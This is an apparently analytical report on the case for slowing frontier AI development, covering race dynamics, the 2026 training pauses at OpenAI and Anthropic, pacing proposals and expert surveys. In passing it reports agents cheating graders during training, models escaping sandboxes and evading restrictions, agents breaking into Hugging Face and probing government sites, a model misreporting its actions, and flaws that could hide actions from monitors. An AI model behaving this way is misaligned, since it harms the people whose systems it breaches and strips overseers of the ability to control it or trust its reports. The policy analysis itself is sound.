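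They lower the payoff when both countries race because of the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war. They also lower the payoff for racing alone because the winner may not achieve dominance, which might require a very large lead. A rival could destroy that lead by stealing the winner's model or sabotaging its data centres. AI companies' security is generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where only level 5 would stop a determined and well-funded state.

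These changes alone do not defeat the case for racing. Each country would get 3 if both held back, the same as a country that raced alone, so holding back would never have a higher payoff than racing. Holding back does better only because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation. Their argument therefore depends on cooperation being possible, which Leicht doubts. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

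Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that it is not clear that China is racing towards superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it to start. The United States would then risk losing the race, starting a war or losing control of the AI. They also doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work, because it requires China to accept defeat without attacking first and the American government to want to use its lead to work on safety.

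Chinese reluctance to race doesn't mean China would agree to slow down. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, rejected calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down. He said that "Development is paramount", as Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*.

A careful country could still make its rivals safer by sharing what it learns. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If a country shares its alignment methods in the same way, they can be useful even if a rival develops advanced AI first.

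The falling-behind argument is convincing against a long pause by one country or company with close rivals. It is much weaker against a joint slowdown, or a short delay by a developer with a comfortable lead. Applying it to a real case requires knowing how many months ahead the leader is, and whether rivals would slow down or speed up if the leader slowed down.

### Does a pause starve safety research?

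In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Belrose objected that this would limit alignment researchers to models they could "already align pretty well". Researchers improve a system by seeing what goes wrong, correcting it and trying again, so they need systems that fail in the relevant ways.

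Belrose regarded the years before GPT-3's release in 2020 as an accidental pause. Safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and mostly worked on theory and small experiments. By her account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then a leading group, later admitted that its efforts had failed.

Later events partly support her view. The behaviour that worries testers in 2026, such as hundreds of agents organising a break-in on a message board, appeared in models far stronger than GPT-4, so researchers could hardly have studied it in 2023. A six-month pause would probably have taught them little about today's models, although it might have given governments time to set up testing bodies and write laws.

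However, Belrose was too hopeful about training. She expected it to remove secret harmful plans almost automatically, because it adjusts the whole network and such plans don't help a model earn approval. But training discourages only what the grader penalizes, as OpenAI found with its cheating agents.

The argument is weaker now because researchers have plenty of faulty models to study. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had agreed on shared safety standards.

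Speed can also leave researchers less time to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note. Anthropic ran into this problem in its long laboratory trial. Stronger models can help with safety research, so a slowdown delays that help. But researchers could keep using existing models during a pause, and some safeguards, such as laws and international agreements, need time more than they need a better model.

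One way to settle this would be to check when researchers could first have found past serious faults. If most were already present in older models but took months of study to find, extra time is valuable. If most were new to each generation of models, a long pause would teach researchers much less.

### What does delay cost?

Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths for each day of delay, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if advanced AI could prevent all those deaths from its first day, a year's delay would save lives overall if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. This calculation includes only people alive today.

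The number of deaths caused by a year's delay is probably lower, because new treatments would still need trials, factories and doctors. But if a delay didn't improve safety, people would die for no benefit.

Delay may also leave people exposed to dangers that already exist. Criminals can use today's models to attack computers, and they would still have those models during a pause in training, while defenders would have to wait for better ones. This argument is most persuasive when a developer gives its strongest model to trusted organisations first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. If careful developers paused while others kept improving models that anyone can download, attackers would gradually catch up with defenders.

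But stronger models would help attackers too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider it unknown which side AI will favour in computer security. Defenders could keep using existing models to find flaws during a pause in training. A hospital that takes three months to install a security update might be safer if new attack methods arrived more slowly.

This suggests slowing some kinds of AI work but not others. Rendall and colleagues think steering development towards technology that favours defenders may be more feasible than restricting AI's capabilities altogether, though they say this needs more research. It would be useful to measure whether, after a stronger model comes out, defenders repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

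### Who would enforce a slowdown?

Belrose argues that even a worldwide pause would do more harm than good, because the global authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. If the pause covered only some countries, she expects illegal laboratories to rent computers abroad and the least careful researchers to join companies in countries without a pause. Enforcement would get harder every year as chips became cheaper, and countries that had paused might be tempted to attack those that hadn't.

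A commenter on her essay replied that the world has mostly contained nuclear weapons without a global dictatorship. Inspectors also might not need to watch ordinary computers. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, frontier training may continue to require very large data centres, which are relatively easy to monitor, though they admit that better algorithms will eventually let developers do more with less hardware. A temporary limit on a few hundred large sites therefore threatens freedom much less than an indefinite ban, which would need ever closer surveillance to keep working.

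Racing can also concentrate power and encourage secrecy. Companies and governments in a race have good reason to hide their methods, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States.

Both racing and slowing down could lead to war. One proposal, called mutually assured AI malfunction, would have states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might provide more time but could end in missile strikes on data centres, and they can't say whether this or a race is more likely to lead to nuclear war.

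Leicht argues that to pass a pause, safety advocates would need allies who care more about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and that those allies would shape the details. The resulting law might restrict the release of AI products but not development inside companies. That could push the most capable models out of public view, and it wouldn't prevent another breach like the one at Hugging Face.

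Governments could test much of this before slowing AI development. If inspectors can confirm how a company uses a large data centre without learning the company's secrets, a joint limit wouldn't require a powerful new authority. Otherwise, Belrose's fears become more plausible.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative

Some sceptics deny that AI needs exceptional treatment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They argue that inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them each have their own limits on how fast they can happen. In their view, a laboratory breakthrough therefore transforms the world slowly enough for people to adapt.

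For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, which means making society better able to resist and recover from harm whatever AI does. The Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay (2025) lists four kinds: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and political capacity for defence, taking steps that help however AI develops, and taking steps that assume people stay in control. In a later essay, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, they argue that keeping AI out of dangerous hands relies on "a single chokepoint", while resilience spreads defences across society. For example, a laboratory that screens orders for dangerous DNA still helps after a dangerous model leaks, whereas a rule that only licensed companies may have the model does not.

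They also warn that governments which neglect resilience may later have to take harsher and less effective measures. This is a good reason to invest in defences now, but a government could do that and also limit the pace of development. They go further, arguing that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, partly by entrenching the inequalities that earlier technologies produced.

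Their case against limits on development depends on AI affecting the world gradually, through products that people choose to adopt. A model can cause harm before anyone adopts it, as happened at Hugging Face. Gradual adoption would also offer less protection if AI began to improve itself rapidly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, accepts that the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity, though he isn't very worried about one. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such self-improvement may already be visible, since AI agents now do so much of the programming in AI development. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the original essay, calls for much greater urgency about regulation and alignment.

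The dispute should become easier to judge as AI does more of the research that improves AI. If progress speeds up sharply inside the companies, slow adoption outside them will be less reassuring. If limited money or hardware, or the need for real experiments, keeps progress steady, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument will look more convincing.

### Do any of these arguments defend skipping evaluations?

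Most of these arguments concern the overall pace of AI and don't justify skipping safety checks. Belrose's argument about learning from mistakes depends on developers evaluating a model's behaviour accurately, since otherwise they won't know what to correct. Leicht wants more transparency and a market for independent testing. Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a central aim of policy, and Narayanan leads a team that studies how to evaluate AI agents.

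The argument that slowing down means falling behind a rival comes closest to defending skipped safety checks. Anyone who believes that the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest has a reason to object to every rule that slows development. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the country couldn't have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves.

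But a check usually takes far less time than a pause. A developer that is six months ahead and spends three weeks testing before a release gives up at most about an eighth of its lead, and less if it keeps training other models in the meantime. The argument from lost lives is also weaker for a short delay. If a year's delay has to lower the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile, a three-week check has to lower it by only about 0.04 points, even if AI could prevent every death.

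Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes the remaining checks less useful, because a country that refuses to ever slow down is less free to act on a bad result.

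## Do developers turn extra time into safety?

OpenAI stopped part of its model training twice in the second half of 2026, and Anthropic postponed a training run. Both companies said they would use the time to make their models safer. Their use of that time is the first practical evidence on whether a slowdown helps, though most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### OpenAI's halt in August

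OpenAI said it slowed down in August because of the Hugging Face breach and because its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. It said Astra played no part in the breach. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman gave the journalist Alex Heath another reason, which was that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any work that let them run code or reach the internet. It then decided task by task what could safely resume. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on the newest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested the new safeguards on smaller runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and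 work on customer products continued. Altman still expected to launch the next model soon and said the delay would affect later ones.

During the halt, OpenAI separated its research systems more strictly from each other and from the internet, and moved safety research into the new environments first. It also extended its monitoring and improved its training graders so that they would catch and discourage more unsafe behaviour. Stopping reinforcement learning was sensible because OpenAI's agents had learned to cheat during it, and more training with the old graders could have strengthened the habit.

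An earlier, smaller pause offers better evidence of a benefit, because the work done during it can be connected with what happened afterwards. After suspending internal use of the model that kept breaking out of its sandbox, OpenAI found that improving the model's results on tests built from its failures also made it behave more safely once people were using it again. However, OpenAI was judging its own model, and tests built from known failures may miss new kinds. Mowshowitz welcomed the pause but doubted that safeguards could fix the underlying problem, which was that the model would get round its restrictions whenever they stopped it from finishing a task.

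### A second halt in September

An incident soon tested the new monitoring. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a mistake in its sandbox's configuration and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI reported that its monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and they ended the run after two and a half hours. In July, OpenAI did not stop its hacking evaluation until eight days after agents broke into Hugging Face.

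That is a large improvement in detection, even considering that one agent visiting a chatbot is a simpler case than hundreds attacking a company. But containment had failed again, a month after OpenAI described its stronger network controls. The response also took longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI allows for its most serious alerts, though this alert may have had a lower priority because the company considered the incident less severe than the one in July.

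OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its latest models and any use of them with tools. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company made the decision on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites that summer. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to have to pause again.

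Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October. That was 11 days after the incident but only six after the announcement, so the full halt may have lasted less than a week. In that time, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed.

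One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software relies on. An attacker could have used it to run code on other people's computers. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but its developers had not released a new version because nobody had realised the error was a security risk. They released one after OpenAI told them, so the halt also made some computers outside OpenAI safer. But a search that found serious flaws in a few days could presumably have taken place before the agents got out.

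Outsiders have confirmed less. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research announced they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes the system as of 21 July, so its findings are little help in judging the August work.

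### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic slowed down without being prompted by an accident. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait longer if necessary. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

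A delay before pretraining has an advantage over one at the end because the new model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can steal it and it can't attack anything while staff work on the safeguards. Security for the weights has to be ready before the weights exist, and engineers can build it without the finished model. Alignment is harder to improve during this delay because researchers can study only the models they already have. Some of the new model's faults may appear only after the six-week delay, and nobody can yet test whether the delay helped.

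Anthropic also began an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable.

### Why Amodei thinks time is worth more now

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. First, he writes that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. Second, he cites the Hugging Face breach. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as the ones in that breach, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

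Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment then to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine and try to correct. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability.

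The first half of this argument is convincing, and it fits Belrose's objection to the pause proposed in 2023. The estimate of a year or two is much less certain because it depends on how quickly alignment research can progress, which nobody has measured. Anthropic would also need almost nine six-week delays to add up to a year.

Amodei proposes three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they could examine training as well as finished models and check that the company kept its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that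 they could verify compliance.

His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns to legislation and sets out five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- Embedded evaluators would have a legal right to their access.
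- A speed limit would prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
- The government would pace the frontier, so that more capable models came only with better safety and security.

Amodei would also let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first.

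### Waiting for a date or waiting for evidence

The speed limit would be a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

A fixed wait is useful because it matters more as development gets faster. Suppose a company takes 120 days to produce each generation of models and makes no progress towards the next one during the wait. A 14-day wait then makes each generation take about 12% longer. If AI has cut the time to 30 days, the same wait adds 47%, and a 90-day wait makes each generation take four times as long. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model. A company might also try to avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, so that no new model counts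 as much more capable.

OpenAI's proposals tie the pace of development to evidence rather than fixed dates. After the breach, OpenAI committed to "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep its safeguards ahead of the risks. It has also proposed safety documentation before frontier training continues, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants voluntary slowdowns across the industry until developers agree on shared standards.

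A rule based on evidence doesn't delay a model that is already safe, and it can hold back a dangerous one for as long as necessary. But somebody has to judge the evidence, which can be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested. A fixed waiting period works even when the tests are poor, although a company could wait it out without doing any safety work.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

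Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and likes the idea of waiting periods. But he thinks Amodei greatly underestimates how much time safety research needs. The group's model gives these median estimates of how far each measure would push back more powerful AI:

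| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In the model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the run can start with better methods. All these estimates are very uncertain, and the one in the first row relies on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in an AI model.

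Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the benefit of such delays. At the rate of learning he assumes, a two-week delay would reduce the hazard by about 4% and a six-week delay by 11%. If Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days, the reduction is less than 1%. But this calculation leaves out some of the benefit. If Anthropic finishes securing its weights before the run starts instead of halfway through, thieves have less opportunity to steal the model, even if it arrives almost as soon as it would have without the delay.

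Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks this would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the project would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

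Lifland and Amodei therefore disagree mainly about how long it takes to learn to align AI that is far more capable than people. The United States' lead might be long enough if the work takes a year or two, but a domestic waiting period of the kind Amodei proposes would be far too short if it takes ten. Neither has a measured rate of progress to support his view. Lifland's plan also carries a greater risk that a rival uses the pause to catch up, although he would end the pause if negotiations failed.

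### Were the pauses for show?

People doubted OpenAI's motives as soon as it announced the August halt. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that some online commenters thought OpenAI was using safety as marketing. Others wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from one caused by a bad run. They also asked what evidence outsiders could see that the new safeguards were good enough.

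The timing of the delays doesn't show whether safety was the real reason for them. OpenAI's investors were already disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's, which made a delay expensive but also gave the company more to gain from a respectable explanation for slow progress. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. A reputation for caution may help it with customers and governments, but a late model could hurt its share price.

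Mowshowitz's objection to Anthropic's strategy applies even if the company is sincere. Amodei says his "race to the top" works best when Anthropic is in the lead, although he admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standards are still "woefully inadequate", so getting rivals to copy them doesn't justify encouraging those rivals to go faster. By that reasoning, the harm from Anthropic competing for the lead could outweigh the good from a six-week delay, even a sincere one.

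Developers' motives matter less if outsiders can check the work. An embedded evaluator could see whether staff spent a pause repairing the sandbox or preparing the next product, and whether a run had been failing before managers stopped it. This makes Amodei's first step useful even to people who don't trust him.

### The White House accord

The US government has asked companies for more checks without asking them to slow down. Trump told reporters in late September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

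The companies promised internal safety controls and outside audits, and Amodei writes that the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On 3 December the White House set the first deadlines, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Each company must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place.

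The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race, but it could make later slowdowns more useful. An auditor who knew a company's controls before a pause could report whether they had improved afterward. This would require the company to give the auditor enough access and let the public see the main findings.

### What the stops have achieved so far

The 2026 slowdowns show that a developer can find and close security holes within days when it pauses development to look for them, but they don't yet show that the models became better aligned or that the chance of a catastrophe fell.

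Nobody knows what OpenAI would have fixed after the Hugging Face breach if it hadn't stopped training. It would surely have repaired some of its systems anyway. Stopping probably still helped, because engineers could rebuild the research environments without powerful agents running inside them, and the company could move computing power to safety work. A company under pressure to finish a run might have left the less urgent repairs for later.

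The number of flaws found is also hard to interpret without knowing how many remain. OpenAI could estimate this by having two teams search separately. If each found ten flaws and five were the same, the usual estimate would be 10 × 10 / 5, or 20 flaws. The teams would have found 15 between them and missed about five. If both teams used the same AI model, they would probably miss the same kinds of flaws, so the true number missed could be much higher. Repeating this after each pause would show whether the defences were improving.

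Most of the results so far concern containment and monitoring, which engineers can often improve in weeks. OpenAI also changed its graders and alignment training, but the effects take longer to appear because researchers have to train new models and observe them in realistic conditions. A short halt is therefore a reasonable response to a leaking sandbox, but it gives researchers too little time to solve alignment. Apollo Research's four-month review inside OpenAI may provide outside evidence on alignment, but is unlikely to finish before spring 2027.

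## What do experts agree on?

Experts widely agree that a company shouldn't release a model that has failed its safety tests, and that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. They are divided on whether AI progress as a whole should slow down, although support for a slowdown seems to have grown since 2023. Surveys have mostly covered overall speed, so the evidence of agreement on testing and competition comes mainly from expert reports, interviews and open letters, which reveal less about what the average expert thinks.

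### How researchers split in 2023

The clearest survey question about speed comes from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop. AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered each of them $50 to take part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 people answered, or 15% of those contacted.

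Each participant saw only some of the questions. One asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the 675 answers:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
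| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

Of 675 respondents, about 38% wanted faster AI progress and 35% wanted slower. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the field was split, with no majority for either direction.

Participants had to assume that every project would change speed together, so they could ignore the worry that careful developers would fall behind careless ones. The question is therefore a better test of views on overall speed than one about a pause in a single country. But "optimistic" covers AI's benefits as well as its dangers. The 38% didn't necessarily think faster progress was safe, because a researcher who thought it made catastrophe slightly more likely could still have chosen it for the sake of new medicines.

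Many of these researchers took the danger seriously. The median participant gave a 5% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction. On a separate question, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize safety research more. If both groups of respondents were typical, at least 35% of researchers wanted more safety research but not slower progress.

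Participants also disagreed about the argument that AI that does nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 who answered, 29% thought it was probably right, 47% thought it was probably wrong, and the rest gave it about an even chance. People who doubt that progress could speed up this much have less reason to want to limit it.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

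Opinion among researchers may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. An increase would make sense after a year in which AI agents broke into other companies' computers and AI took over much of the work of building its successors. But the change from 35% to over half probably doesn't measure any shift accurately, because frontier development is narrower than all AI progress, and people can support a slowdown as a policy for reasons that have little to do with optimism. The size of any majority also depends on whether a survey offers the current speed as an answer, which more than a quarter of participants chose in 2023.

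In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), about four in ten AI researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% supported it. A researcher who is happy with the current pace could also oppose going as fast as possible, so this result doesn't show that four in ten want a slowdown. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development.

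Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a University College London team surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and found that the existential threat was not among their main concerns. Tech Brew was probably describing the same survey, so the two accounts shouldn't count as separate evidence. Researchers may also want slower progress because they worry about jobs, misinformation or the use of people's work without permission, so support for slowing down doesn't always mean they think speed causes catastrophe.

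Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common worries were that power would become concentrated and that AI would speed up its own development out of public view. They disagreed about how soon this might happen and what governments should do.

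Field and colleagues also found that university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. The company researchers may know more, because they see models long before anyone else. They may also believe more strongly in their own products. We can't tell from 25 interviews which explanation is right.

Several surveys have asked people who study risk or policy instead of people who build AI. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that its researchers and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) consulted 272 experts from industry, academia, government and the community. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions more than once and sees a summary of the group's views between rounds. The panel judged 24 risks for 2025 to 2030 and gave 18 of them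 at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). MIT Sloan, the business school where two of the researchers work, describes these risks as far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk.

If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. That is hard to reconcile with the 5% chance that the median researcher gave in 2023 for an extremely bad outcome in the long run. Either the 18 risks overlap heavily or the panel counted much smaller disasters as catastrophes. The figures also measure how dangerous the experts think AI is overall, without separating out the danger that comes from haste.

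Policy experts largely agree that governments are falling behind AI. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Delphi study of European AI policy, found that 81% of its panel thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop faster than governments could regulate it over the next ten years. Judging by the percentages, the panel probably had only about 22 people. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts, and only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI.

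*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, an Institute for Security and Technology survey of national security practitioners, comes closer to addressing the trade-off between speed and safety. Respondents compared the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe with the threshold they would set for it when pushing for continued US leadership in AI. For 61%, the probability was already at or above that threshold. Respondents answered before the 2026 incidents in which companies lost control of frontier models, so a survey today might find more concern.

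This is not an international consensus. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a joint survey of American and Chinese experts on AI's risks and how best to address them, but predicts "many contradictory responses and no clear majority". It also predicts that views will converge as the risks become more apparent.

### Agreement about testing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the best summary of expert opinion on safety evaluations. A team of more than 30 people wrote it with help from senior advisers, including leading researchers from several countries. According to the report, reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because of the evaluation awareness described earlier.

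The report also gives an example of testing that changed what companies did. In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company that skipped those tests might not have known it had a reason to add safeguards.

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the same report. This suggests broad industry agreement that developers should test for dangerous abilities and plan for what they find, though a company can publish a framework and still rush the tests.

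Safety work has support even among experts who think people exaggerate the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. In the same survey, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

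The study also compared safety researchers with academics and engineers. Safety researchers agreed much less that people overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 1.57 against more than 3.2 in each of the other groups. All three groups disagreed about equally that safety work wastes time, with averages between 1.86 and 2.29. The safety researchers' averages are consistent with a group of just seven people, so this comparison may rest on very few answers. The statement about wasting time also covers safety work in general, which includes much more than evaluations.

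Alan Chan, a research fellow at GovAI, has linked limited testing to harm more directly. At a briefing in September 2026, he said that models inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He called missing cyber safeguards and too little adversarial testing "potentially a factor in some of the recent incidents" (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). But Chan didn't point to a specific case, and the public evidence supports little more than a possible link.

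Three British academics agreed about testing but disagreed about speed when responding to OpenAI's decision to hold back a new model in late September 2026. OpenAI held it back because it had not met the company's safety standards. The model had problems staying within what users had authorised and accurately reporting what it had done. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collects the academics' responses, and all three welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

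The experts disagreed about what to do next. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford saw "real momentum for a slowdown" and wanted people to work out how to use a pause well. Baronchelli would slow the deployment of models with unresolved risks but continue the research needed to understand them. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that slowing down "isn't the point" and wanted governments to set enforceable limits on what companies can do.

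Some experts also dissent on testing, but they mostly argue, as Häggström does, that the tests are too weak. No expert named here recommends releasing models with fewer checks to make them safer.

### What the open letters asked for

The open letters that people often cite as proof of a consensus contain different requests. People who signed the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked for the immediate six-month pause that Belrose opposed, and wanted developers to use the time to agree on shared safety rules that outsiders could audit.

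In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. This was more drastic than a six-month pause but narrower, because a signatory could want faster progress in medical AI or today's chatbots and still oppose building a system far more capable than people.

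In July 2026, a week after the Hugging Face breach became public, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a vice president responsible for AI safety at Google. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

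The AI workers wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time" and that it lacked the technical and governance tools to do so. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some news reports missed this distinction. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, said that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more accurately described a request for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary".

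Some signatories wanted more than the statement asked for. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that, to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. But only 76 people, about one signatory in fifteen, left a comment, so nobody can tell how many of the others shared Gao's view.

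The statement is the best evidence that experts agree about competition. Its signatories, who work at competing AI companies, wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. However, pressure not to slow down isn't quite the same as pressure to skip tests.

The signatories committed themselves to less on overall speed. They saw "a real risk" of a future in which AI does most AI research and its capabilities accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. Someone could agree with that and still think today's speed is acceptable.

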